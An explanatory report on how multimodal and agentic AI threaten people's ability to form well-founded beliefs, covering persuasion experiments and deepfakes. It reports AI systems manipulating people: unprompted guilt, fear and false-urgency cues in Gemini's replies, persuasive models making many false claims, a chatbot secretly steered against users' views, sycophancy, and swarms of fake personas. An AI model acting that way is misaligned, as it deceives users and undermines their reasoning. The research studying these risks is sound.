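# Epistemic risks of multimodal and agentic AI, and what risk-management frameworks should cover

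## What epistemic risk is, and what multimodal and agentic AI add

Epistemic risk is the risk that people or institutions lose the ability to form well-founded beliefs. A belief is well founded when its holder's confidence matches the strength of the evidence. A juror weighing a recording, a bank clerk recognising a customer's voice and an electoral commission investigating a fraud report all depend on this ability. AI affects it because AI systems can now make the material that people treat as evidence, answer their questions directly, and act online on their behalf.

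John Wihbey used the term "epistemic risk" in a paper on AI and democracy. He worried that chatbots and agents might come to structure most public sources of information, so that machine judgements would influence what becomes public knowledge. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) defines the term more broadly, as risks to humanity's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs, reason well, and keep its information environment healthy. The narrower definition is more practical in one respect, because one can check whether a particular court or newsroom still has the ability.

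The ability can fail in three ways. People may come to believe what is false, or they may stop believing what is true. The third and least obvious failure is that their judgements may stop being independent, so that agreement among many people is no longer much evidence that they are right.

### What a piece of evidence is worth

The likelihood ratio measures the worth of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 is worthless, since one would expect to see it just as often either way. Evidence with a ratio of 100 should move a reasonable person a long way. How far follows from a form of Bayes' theorem:

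odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

In an invented example, a voter hears a rumour that a mayor took a bribe and gives it odds of 1 to 20, a little under 5%. Then a video of the handover appears. Suppose such a video would surface in 20% of cases where a mayor took a bribe, but in only 0.1% of cases where no bribe happened, because staging one with lookalikes is expensive and risky. The likelihood ratio is 200, so the odds rise to 10 to 1 and the voter can be about 91% sure. If forgery becomes cheap enough that such a video would surface in 5% of the innocent cases, the ratio drops to 4, and the same video supports a confidence of only about 17%.

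A voter who still trusts video as much as they used to will be 91% sure that the mayor took a bribe when the evidence supports only 17%, and will often believe something false. A voter who dismisses all video stays below 5% even when the footage comes with good proof of its origin, and so misses things that are true. Even a voter who makes no mistake now reaches only 17%, instead of 91%, when the mayor did take the bribe and the video is real. Cheap forgery therefore does damage even among people it doesn't deceive, which is easy to overlook if one counts only successful deceptions.

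Independence matters when there is more than one piece of evidence. Say five people tell the voter that the mayor is corrupt, and each report on its own has a ratio of 3. If the five reached their views separately, the ratios multiply to 243, and odds of 1 to 20 become roughly 12 to 1. (Strictly, the ratios multiply only if, whether the claim is true or false, one report makes the next no more likely.) If all five are repeating one post, they count as one piece of evidence with a ratio of 3, and the voter should stop at about 13%. The voter sees only that five people agree, so can't tell the two cases apart.

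Nobody can reliably estimate most of these probabilities outside an invented case. The ratio is still useful because using it requires asking how easily the evidence could exist if the claim were false, a question people tend to skip. AI mostly affects the answer to that question.

### Systems that see, speak and act

A multimodal system is an AI system that takes in or produces more than one of text, images, audio and video. Examples include a chatbot that accepts photographs and talks, and a video generator that turns a typed sentence into a clip.

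An agentic system, or AI agent, pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and its own intermediate results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes how developers usually build agents. They wrap a model in extra software, called scaffolding, which gives it tools such as memory, a web browser and control of a computer. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and the system plans, takes a step, reads the result and picks the next step, with much less human help than a chatbot needs. Many systems are both multimodal and agentic.

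Multimodal AI adds, first, the ability to generate realistic records. A photograph or voice recording used to have a high likelihood ratio because it was hard to produce one without the event. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems now make photorealistic images and short high-definition videos from simple text prompts. This makes it easier to fabricate content that passes for a record of something that never happened or for the work of someone who did not make it.

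Multimodal AI can also hold live spoken conversations. Unlike a listener who can only inspect a recording, someone who doubts a caller can interrupt, change the subject or ask about recent events. A fitting answer in the right voice used to be good evidence of the caller's identity, but a system that listens and speaks in real time can pass much of this test if it has the background knowledge. Such a system can also adapt its manipulation (influence that bypasses or weakens the target's reasoning) to the person during the conversation.

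Agents mostly add persistence and reach. An agent with memory can keep up one persona for weeks, recall what the target said earlier and try again after a failed attempt. With tools, it can also look up the target, open accounts, publish, or probe a server for documents worth leaking. Agents can also coordinate. Bengio and colleagues use "multi-agent system" for a network of agents that interact and may adapt to each other's behaviour and goals. Such a network is an AI swarm if it runs many personas with lasting identities and little human direction. A swarm directly undermines the independence of sources, because five of its personas can look like strangers who agree when they are all one source.

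The amount of this work that agents can do without help has grown quickly. Using evidence up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues found that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour, and cited an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks agents can manage doubles roughly every seven months. By late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Skill at coding is weak evidence of skill at persuasion, but running a months-long deception also requires keeping a long project on track.

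The combination of multimodal and agentic AI should worry the targets of forgery, as an ordinary office fraud illustrates. An accounts clerk gets an email from a director asking for a payment, then a phone call in the director's voice, then a scanned contract. Each item alone might be modest evidence that the request is genuine, and a sensible clerk multiplies their likelihood ratios. If one agent produced all three, multiplying is a mistake because the items are not independent. Checking through a second channel helps only when that channel is really separate, for instance when the clerk rings the director back on a number already on file.

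### Misuse, error and slow change

AI can cause these losses through deliberate misuse, unintended error, or slow changes in how people think and where they get their information. Bengio and colleagues similarly sort AI risks in general into malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic risks". They use the last term for risks that arise as widespread use of AI changes behaviour, organisations and society. But in European Union law, systemic risk means a large-scale risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, so it could also cover deliberate manipulation.

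Misuse occurs when a person uses AI to persuade others of something, whether or not it is true. Errors can create false beliefs that nobody intended. For example, a model may invent a fact or tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or confirming mistaken beliefs, yet their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. An agent can also send a message or publish a page containing an error before any human has looked at it. Some cases combine misuse and error, as when a person plants false material so that an AI assistant repeats it.

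Much recent writing on epistemic risk focuses on slow change. Yang and colleagues name three primary mechanisms of epistemic decline. First, AI can persuade and manipulate people, either through deliberate misuse for political or economic ends or unintentionally through sycophancy. Second, it encourages people to hand over mental work, known as cognitive offloading, in a way that Yang and colleagues consider different in kind from earlier technologies. Third, feedback loops between people and AI systems, and among AI systems, narrow the range of ideas that both draw on. They argue that this narrowing already makes ideas more alike and may later fragment them, and that the three mechanisms probably amplify one another. They also think AI could be an unprecedented means of improving how people reason, though not by default.

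The evidence on offloading is suggestive but uneven. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours unaided was about 6% lower three months after AI support arrived. This is only one study, though it measured a skill in a working setting. They also report a survey of 666 people in which heavier users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking. The scores were self-assessed, and the correlation may arise because people who dislike hard thinking use AI more. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) distinguish skills, which people acquire through practice, from basic abilities such as working memory. They argue that offloading the practice will almost certainly harm the skill, while the basic abilities may prove more resilient. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), nobody has yet established that chatbots' humanlike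 manner contributes causally to sustained offloading.

People can offload beliefs as well as tasks. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses "belief offloading" for cases where someone endorses a claim primarily because an AI system did. The paper distinguishes assisted cases, where the person works through reasons and comparisons the system offers, from automated ones. It also distinguishes beliefs that have little effect on others, such as which shop to go to, from beliefs that change many others. Agents may increase this reliance on AI. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) raises the possibility that an agent that solves problems before its user has stated them could weaken the user's curiosity, and that heavy personalisation could cut people off from unfamiliar views.

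Growing sameness is a loss of independence, as in the example of the five agreeing acquaintances. If a thousand people ask one model and repeat its answer, their agreement provides about as much evidence as the answer alone. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted towards its opinions, both in the text and in their own views. Sourati (2026), writing on how language models make expression and thought more alike, points out that some standardisation is useful because too much diversity makes communication and coordination harder. Sameness is therefore harmful when people mistake it for independent confirmation or when it drives out minority views.

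What follows nevertheless focuses mostly on misuse and error, because they suit a risk-management framework better. A developer can test a model for them before release, and can change or withhold the model. Slow change comes from millions of people using many products, and doesn't begin with any single model's release. Bengio and colleagues note that layered safeguards mainly address accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and may do less against systemic risks. They also say that researchers cannot yet easily tell a temporary adjustment to new tools from a lasting loss. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), which offers evidence of gradual harm to individuals, likewise describes the existing evidence as limited.

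Slow change is not necessarily a smaller danger than the other two, and it affects how much harm they do. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants answered difficult questions and could always decline. The experimenters chose questions on which the AI advice was wrong. Access to that advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, even when the advice appeared on screen unrequested. Participants with access answered more questions, got them right about a third as often as people without AI, and felt nearly twice as confident. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for mistakes restored only some of the caution. Real assistants are wrong far less often, so we can infer little about everyday use from the drop in accuracy. The reduced willingness to decline is the more important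 result, because declining protects people when an assistant errs or someone has tampered with its sources.

### The steps and scope of a framework

A risk-management framework is a set of rules for identifying, assessing, reducing, accepting and monitoring risks. A risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Bengio and colleagues divide the same work into four parts (identification, analysis and evaluation, mitigation, and governance), which include acceptance and monitoring. Suppose a company is about to release a system that can hold a conversation in a copied voice.

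1. Identify. The company works out how harm could come about, usually by threat modelling, a structured account of who might misuse the system, against whom and by what route. One route here runs from a clip of someone's speech to a phone call to that person's parents.
2. Assess. It estimates how likely and how bad each harm is and compares the result with criteria it has already set. It might measure how often listeners accept the copied voice, and have a red team, testers who play the attacker, look for ways round the safeguards. A red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low.
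3. Reduce. It can demand proof that the voice's owner consents, vet customers, or release the system to a small group first.
4. Accept. Some risk remains after all this, the residual risk, and somebody has to decide whether to live with it. Some companies look at marginal risk, meaning what their model adds to what existing tools already make possible. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision before release.
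5. Monitor. After release the company watches for misuse and collects reports of incidents, and what it learns goes back into the first step.

A framework's scope determines which harms and systems these steps cover and who must carry them out. A harm outside the scope gets no threat model or test, however serious it is. For example, a framework that covers cyberattacks may define the harm as stolen data and broken machines, which would leave out a break-in carried out only to slip a forged document into a genuine leak.

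The choice of systems also matters. A model is the trained program, while a system also includes the interface, tools and other software around it. Tests on a bare model can miss what the same model does once it has a browser, a memory and an email account. A framework that applies only to the largest models will not cover a small, specialised voice-cloning tool.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* finds that responsibility for agents is spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and the open-source community, and concludes that no single actor can make agents reliable, secure and trustworthy. Responsibility for harms to belief is spread even more widely, including to the social network that carries a deceptive clip and the bank that releases money because a voice sounds familiar.

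## Manipulation: how it differs from persuasion and how well AI does it

Advertisers, doctors, campaigners and friends all try to change people's minds, and most of the time nobody objects. A rule against manipulation by AI therefore needs to distinguish it from ordinary persuasion. Google DeepMind's tests are based on a scheme from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024). *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) turned that scheme into working definitions.

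Persuasion, in this scheme, is any influence aimed at changing what someone believes or does. Rational persuasion uses facts and reasons that the target can examine and reject, and the persuader is open about the goal. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the target's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a common bias or misrepresenting the evidence. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. Coercion and nudging are separate categories. Coercion takes options away, for instance through threats, while nudging changes only how options are presented, as when a canteen manager puts fruit at eye level.

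The philosophers behind this scheme don't fully agree about what makes an influence manipulative. Robert Noggle argues that a manipulator induces a "faulty mental state", such as a false belief or disproportionate guilt or fear. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum emphasise that manipulation is hidden, which describes online targeting well but not guilt trips, since people often see those coming and give in anyway. Michael Klenk argues that manipulation is only sometimes hidden but always careless, meaning that the manipulator doesn't much care whether the target ends up with good reasons. Klenk's account suits AI best, because it can be applied without proving that a program intended anything. If a developer trains a model to send whichever reply changes opinions most, the process is careless in this sense even when most of the replies are true.

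### Two hard cases

Suppose a chatbot gives someone six true arguments for a high-speed railway and leaves out every argument against it. If the listener knows that the chatbot speaks for the railway's backers, they can allow for that and look up the other side. But a listener who thinks the chatbot is neutral will take its silence about drawbacks as evidence that there are few. The silence is almost no evidence of that, because the chatbot would have left out the drawbacks however many there were. Giving only these six arguments is therefore manipulation if the chatbot hides that it was told to promote the railway, though it would be rational persuasion from a declared campaigner.

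An AI system that gives sound advice in a warm voice is harder to classify. Warmth is no reason to believe a claim about a medicine, but it doesn't necessarily weaken anyone's reasoning, and a frightened patient may well think more clearly when the doctor is kind. One test is whether the voice would have worked just as well with bad advice. If the developer tuned it so that people would stop checking the advice, the method is manipulative even when the advice is good. Similarly, Akbulut and colleagues count an appeal to fear as manipulative only if it exaggerates or invents a danger.

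Akbulut and colleagues separate two kinds of harm, and the example of good advice in a manipulative voice shows why. Process harm is the wrong done to a person's reasoning, and every attempt at manipulation involves it. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the new belief or action is against the person's interests. A scam email that its reader recognizes as a scam causes process harm but no outcome harm. The distinction also matters for regulation, because the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative practices only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

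### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

Each kind of harm has its own measure. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative techniques, and efficacy is how much talking to it changes people's beliefs or actions. Akbulut and colleagues measured both for Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments covering public policy, finance and health in three countries. The experiments had 10,101 participants, with 3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India.

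Participants first gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100. They might rate a policy such as facial recognition in public places, split a hypothetical $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, or choose between two food supplements. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The others chatted for at least five exchanges with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of moving them one way. Under "explicit steering", the researchers told it to use particular manipulative techniques. Under "non-explicit steering", they gave it the goal without any techniques and told it not to deceive anyone or make things up.

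Afterwards, participants gave their view again and had two chances to act on it. One was a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser. The other was to give up part of a cash bonus for a donation or a supplement trial, or stake it on their investment strategy. The researchers had invented the charities, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

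The results are odds ratios that compare each version of the chatbot with the cards. In finance, 153 of the 435 people who started out on the other side switched after reading the cards, and 327 of 502 switched after talking to the explicitly steered model. The odds of switching were 153 to 282 with the cards and 327 to 175 with the model, and dividing the second by the first gives an odds ratio of 3.44. The share who switched was 35% with the cards and 65% with the model, so an odds ratio of 3.44 does not mean that 3.44 times as many people switched.

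Each cell in the table gives the odds ratio for explicit steering, then for non-explicit steering. A value of 1 means no difference from the cards, and an asterisk marks a difference that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. "Strengthened" means people moved at least half the remaining distance towards the extreme of the side they already favoured.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
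|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | 1.46* / 1.39* | 4.76* / 3.53* | 1.04 / 0.73* |
| Switched sides | 2.10* / 1.83* | 3.44* / 3.05* | 1.42* / 0.79 |
| Commitment in principle | 1.34* / 1.25* | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Commitment of money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52* / 1.38* | 1.16 / 1.02 |

Gemini changed beliefs about policy and finance more than the cards did, but its effect on what people did with their money was smaller and less consistent. About 15% of those who discussed policy with the explicitly steered model donated, compared with 12% of those who read cards, a difference that could be due to chance. In finance, 62% of the model group staked their bonus, compared with 52% of the card group.

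One exception was in health, where half of the people who talked to the non-explicitly steered model strengthened their existing preference, compared with 58% of those who read the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safeguards on health topics kept it close to the supplied information, which made the conversation dull. Participants rated this version's knowledge at 2.8 out of 5 on health and 4.3 on policy. The cards may also have been unusually effective because they were written as reviews by other users.

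Subjects are hard to compare because the cards strengthened the beliefs of 58% of readers in health but only 17% in finance. Explicitly steered Gemini strengthened beliefs in 59% of cases in health and 49% in finance, so its very large odds ratio in finance is due in good part to the weak cards. Given this and the differences between tasks, the results don't establish that AI is best at manipulating people about money. Results also varied by country, with Indian participants differing significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. On health and policy, Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less often but committed to action more often.

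### Why more manipulation did not mean more effect

To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight cues in Gemini's replies: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, casting doubt on the user's surroundings, casting doubt on the user's perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. They counted these only in the policy chats. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% without it. The lower figure is perhaps more troubling because nobody had asked for those cues.

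Both figures are rough because another language model did the counting. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but only 57% on a set chosen to be difficult. People find such cases hard too, and often disagree about whether a reply exaggerates a danger or merely describes it.

Using more than three times as many cues had hardly any extra effect. The odds ratios for policy under the two kinds of steering are close, and the differences could be due to chance. One reason may be that the cues worked in different directions. People changed their minds less often in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more often in those where Gemini maligned other groups or cast doubt on the people and institutions around the user. These are only correlations, and the causation may be reversed, because a model may appeal to fear when people are already resisting.

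Another possible reason is that both versions of Gemini argued one side with a hidden goal, which may have produced most of the effect. Such an argument is manipulative in itself by the railway test, but none of the eight cues covers it.

The result also doesn't show that manipulative techniques are harmless or ineffective. Explicit steering beat non-explicit steering on three measures (strengthened beliefs about finance, and both belief measures in health), but nobody counted cues in those chats. The evidence does support measuring propensity and efficacy separately, which is useful for a company like Google that has a manipulation threshold to test against.

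### Facts, true and false

Most other experiments measure how persuasive AI is without separating manipulation from rational persuasion. In the largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

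The experimental conditions moved opinion by 9.4 points on average. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it wrote. Between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later, so the change in opinion was not just politeness toward the researchers.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested what makes a model more persuasive. Using ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size but with different later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers then trained a second model on some 56,000 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, level with a version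 of the much larger GPT-4o. An actor with little money can therefore build a highly persuasive model outside the control of any large developer.

Giving people information was the most persuasive of the eight strategies tested. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to a listener's moral values did worse than that basic instruction. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Lin and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) similarly found that chatbots persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

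Many of the claims were false, however. Fact-checking rated 81% of claims across all the conversations as accurate. When the researchers told the newer and more persuasive version of GPT-4o to use information, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, and about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

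The falsehoods look like a by-product of making many claims quickly, because the model seems to run out of good ones, though the reason a claim is false makes little difference to the listener. In one condition, Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to use made-up information, and it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive.

### AI against human persuaders

At the end of 2025, the evidence suggested that AI and humans were about equally persuasive. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled the existing studies and found no significant difference between the two. However, results varied a lot between studies, and the choice of model, the subject and the design of the conversation together explained about 82% of that variation. Because the set-ups differed so much, the average is a poor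 guide to how persuasive the best systems are in live conversation.

In many earlier studies comparing AI with human persuaders, the humans also had no particular reason to try hard. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025; also known as Schoenegger and colleagues, after the study's earlier first author) paid human persuaders for success in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Quiz takers, who earned money for correct answers, chatted with a person or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet while answering ten questions. The persuader tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others.

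Quiz takers who worked alone got 70% of answers right. Accuracy rose to 82% when Claude argued for the right answer and to 78% when a paid human did. It fell to 55% when Claude argued for the wrong answer and to 62% when a human did. Claude was therefore better than paid humans at both helping and misleading. DeepSeek v3 significantly outperformed humans only at misleading, and that comparison is weaker because the human data came from the earlier experiment.

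Claude's advantage over human persuaders started at about 13 points on the first question and shrank by roughly one point per question. People who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one later went along with it 60% of the time instead of 73%. Human persuaders saw no such drop. This is one of the more hopeful findings in the field, but it depends on people being able to notice that the AI is wrong. People taking a quiz sometimes can, but few voters could spot a false claim about the cost of a railway.

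In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with much stronger human persuaders, including the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with a non-political chat, random members of the public moved opinion by 4.7 points, canvassers by 6.9, tournament winners by 7.2, elite debaters by 8.3 and AI by about 13. After coaching from the same AI, the debaters moved opinion by 9.7 points, but that improvement could be due to chance.

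Speed seems to explain most of the gap. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and pace, it only tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

A third hard case for the definition of manipulation arises when a persuader makes 37 claims in a conversation of about 14 minutes, or one every 23 seconds. Listeners could examine any one of these claims, but not all of them. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were also associated with about as much persuasion as true ones. Rational persuasion requires evidence that the target can examine, so a rapid series of unchecked claims arguably falls outside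 it, even if the speaker believes them all.

The AI's advantage mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

### Changing minds and getting people to act

In the same project, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could donate any part of a real £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21p and the canvassers by 7p. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

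Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested slightly more demanding actions. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could sign a real petition with their own name and email address. Across two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI raised the signing rate by 13 percentage points in the first and 20 in the second.

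Across models and strategies, AI's effect on support for a petition had no detectable relation to its effect on signing. Information about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised the signing rate by 16 points. A mixture of every strategy, including emotional appeals and talk of future regret, raised it by 24. AI changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the cause, but got signatures mostly from those who already did. A test that measures only opinions would miss much of AI's effect on what people do, including its ability to mobilise people who already agree with its operator.

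### The dispute over personalisation

Many people's greatest fear is an AI that tailors its arguments to the person it is targeting. Evidence conflicts on how much this tailoring adds to persuasion. Matz and colleagues (2024) found that AI messages fitted to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than general ones. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested three kinds of personalisation, ranging from telling the model what the person thought and why to training it on people's age, politics and other details. Personalisation increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1 point.

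*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive than human opponents in 64.4% of debates where the two were not equally persuasive. This widely repeated figure compares a personalised AI with a person, so it doesn't show how much the personal information added. Measuring that requires comparing the AI with and without the information, as Hackenburg and colleagues did.

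Their result is strong evidence that a few demographic facts and a short statement of opinion help little in an argument about policy. They didn't test an agent that has read someone's messages for a year and knows about their debts or divorce. Besides choosing arguments, such an agent could use personal details to impersonate a colleague or pick a moment when the target is tired.

### Voices, faces and everyday use

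Nearly all of these experiments used typed text, and the few studies of voice and video have mixed results. In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared the effects of talking to an animated avatar, typing to a chatbot, and having no conversation. Their 576 American participants chose between more and less sustainable products on a screen. The avatars represented a beluga whale, Greta Thunberg, Emma Watson and an unnamed woman, and all four increased sustainable choices more than the text chatbot did.

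The fairest comparison is between the unnamed woman and the text chatbot, which had similarly neutral personas and the same facts. But the woman also had a face, a voice and spoken conversation, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. Participants also didn't buy anything. About two months later 287 people returned, some of whom had had a further session in the meantime. The whale's group still made more sustainable choices than people who had had no conversation. The whale did not significantly outperform the other avatars.

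Other research gives less reason to expect a large effect from speech or video. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite an experiment in which text, voice and avatar versions of one system had similar main effects. Hackenburg and colleagues cite work that found only a small advantage for video over text in political messages. Speech might even reduce AI's main advantage, because people can't listen to 294 words in an instant. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) says Google DeepMind plans to study audio, video, images and agents next.

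*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) suggests that whether people are using a chatbot in the ordinary way affects persuasion far more than the choice of medium does. The researchers built a chatbot with web search and voice, and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The others had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income, like those in the survey experiments.

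Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread). The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the policy had been on a ballot, the secret persuasion would have shifted the vote by an estimated 1 percentage point, which could easily be zero, and the open conversation by an estimated 21 points.

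The secret chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw the subject, even after the researchers added suggested topics and an economics story to the platform. Rarity explains only part of the weak result, because the estimated effect was still just 0.068 standard deviations among people who did receive the argument. A typical secret conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in an open one, and such brief mentions may not persuade much.

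Users of the secret chatbot were also slightly more likely to call it biased and think it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company that pushed harder would probably lose more customers. But Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, kept them restrained, and told participants in advance that they might meet persuasive information. A company could also train a model to persuade or draw its answers from slanted sources, and the experiment didn't test the effects of either.

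### What a paid conversation can show

In a survey experiment, researchers pay participants for their attention and randomly assign them to models. Differences between the groups are therefore good evidence of the conversation's effect and of which model or technique persuades more. This is a fair way to measure how persuasive a model can be once someone is listening, but it can't show how many people will listen outside the study, for how long, or what they will hear from the other side afterwards.

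Reach currently limits a chatbot's effect on public opinion more than skill does. The average effect on a population is roughly the share of people reached, multiplied by the effect on each of them and by the fraction of that effect that lasts. If one voter in twenty had a conversation like those in the 2026 study of expert persuaders, an immediate effect of 12.9 points among them would average about 0.6 points across all voters, and a remaining effect of 1.9 points would average about 0.1. In the last week of September 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, according to figures that Velez and colleagues cite.

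The same calculation is a poor guide to fraud or to pressure on a single official, because the attacker needs only one person and can choose whom to approach. The field experiment also does not settle what happens when the AI starts the conversation, poses as a human, or is already a trusted companion. Experiments can explore some of this, but only when the stakes are low. Researchers can ethically test whether a chatbot can sell someone an invented supplement, but not whether it can persuade them to stop taking their heart medicine.

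## Fabrication: what fake images, voices and videos do to evidence

Fabrication means making content that passes for a record of something that did not happen, or for the work of someone who did not make it. A video of a minister taking a bribe at a meeting that never took place is a fabrication. So is a voice message that a stranger made with a copy of your sister's voice, even if every word in it is true. Unlike manipulation, fabrication does not have to bypass a person's reasoning, because someone who reasons carefully from a forged recording still arrives at a false belief.

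Whether something is a fabrication doesn't depend on the technique used to make it. After the fall of the Paris Commune in 1871, the photographer Eugène Appert posed actors in execution scenes, replaced their heads in the photographs with those of communards, and sold the results as photographs of the Commune's crimes. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, gives this as one of many precedents for deepfakes, which are realistic images, recordings and videos made with machine learning. A film studio that uses the same software to make an actor look younger isn't fabricating anything, as long as the audience knows it is watching a film.

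Factual errors and satire are related to fabrication but need different remedies. An AI model that gets the date of a treaty wrong has made an error, not a fabrication, because nobody meant to pass anything off as genuine. Satire isn't meant to pass as genuine either, but people can mistake it for the real thing. In 2018 the Flemish Socialist Party posted a deepfake of Donald Trump urging Belgium to leave environmental treaties. The party later said it had only wanted to start a conversation, but some commenters apparently thought the video was real (Rini, 2020, *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*).

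Cropping a picture or correcting its colours is harmless, but editing becomes fabrication when the result shows something that didn't happen, such as when someone slows down a speech until the speaker seems drunk. Researchers call such crude edits cheapfakes. Genuine footage with a false caption, such as an old bombing presented as last night's, is a separate problem. Forgery-detection software will correctly pass it because nothing in the file is fake.

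### How much a video can prove

The philosopher Don Fallis argues in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) that deepfakes reduce the amount of information videos carry. He uses Brian Skyrms's account, in which a signal carries information by changing the probabilities of possible states of the world. When forgery became easy, the video of the mayor in the earlier example lost value because it changed those probabilities less.

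In a hypothetical country with 10,000 officials, 1%, or 100, have taken a bribe. A real video of the act surfaces for half of the guilty. While forgery is expensive, a fake surfaces for only 0.1% of the innocent, so a video is 500 times as likely to surface for a guilty official as for an innocent one. When forgery becomes cheap and fakes surface for 5% of the innocent, this likelihood ratio drops to 10.

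| | Forgery is expensive | Forgery is cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty officials with a real video against them | 50 | 50 |
| Innocent officials with a fake video against them | about 10 | 495 |
| Chance that an official in such a video is guilty | 83% | 9% |

Easy forgery also protects the guilty. The same 50 guilty officials are on film in both columns. A ministry that dismisses people only when it is at least 80% sure of their guilt would dismiss all 50 in the first column and none in the second. If it dismissed everyone on film in the second column, it would dismiss 495 innocent people along with the 50 guilty ones. A guilty official who calls the video fake adds no evidence, since an innocent one would say the same, but the denial is plausible because 495 others could make it truthfully.

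More evidence can repair some of the damage. A second independent video with a ratio of 10 would raise the chance of guilt to about 50%, and a third would raise it to about 91%. But as Rini points out, deepfakes make it easy to respond to a challenge. Someone whose first recording is doubted can generate another to support it, and then the videos are not independent.
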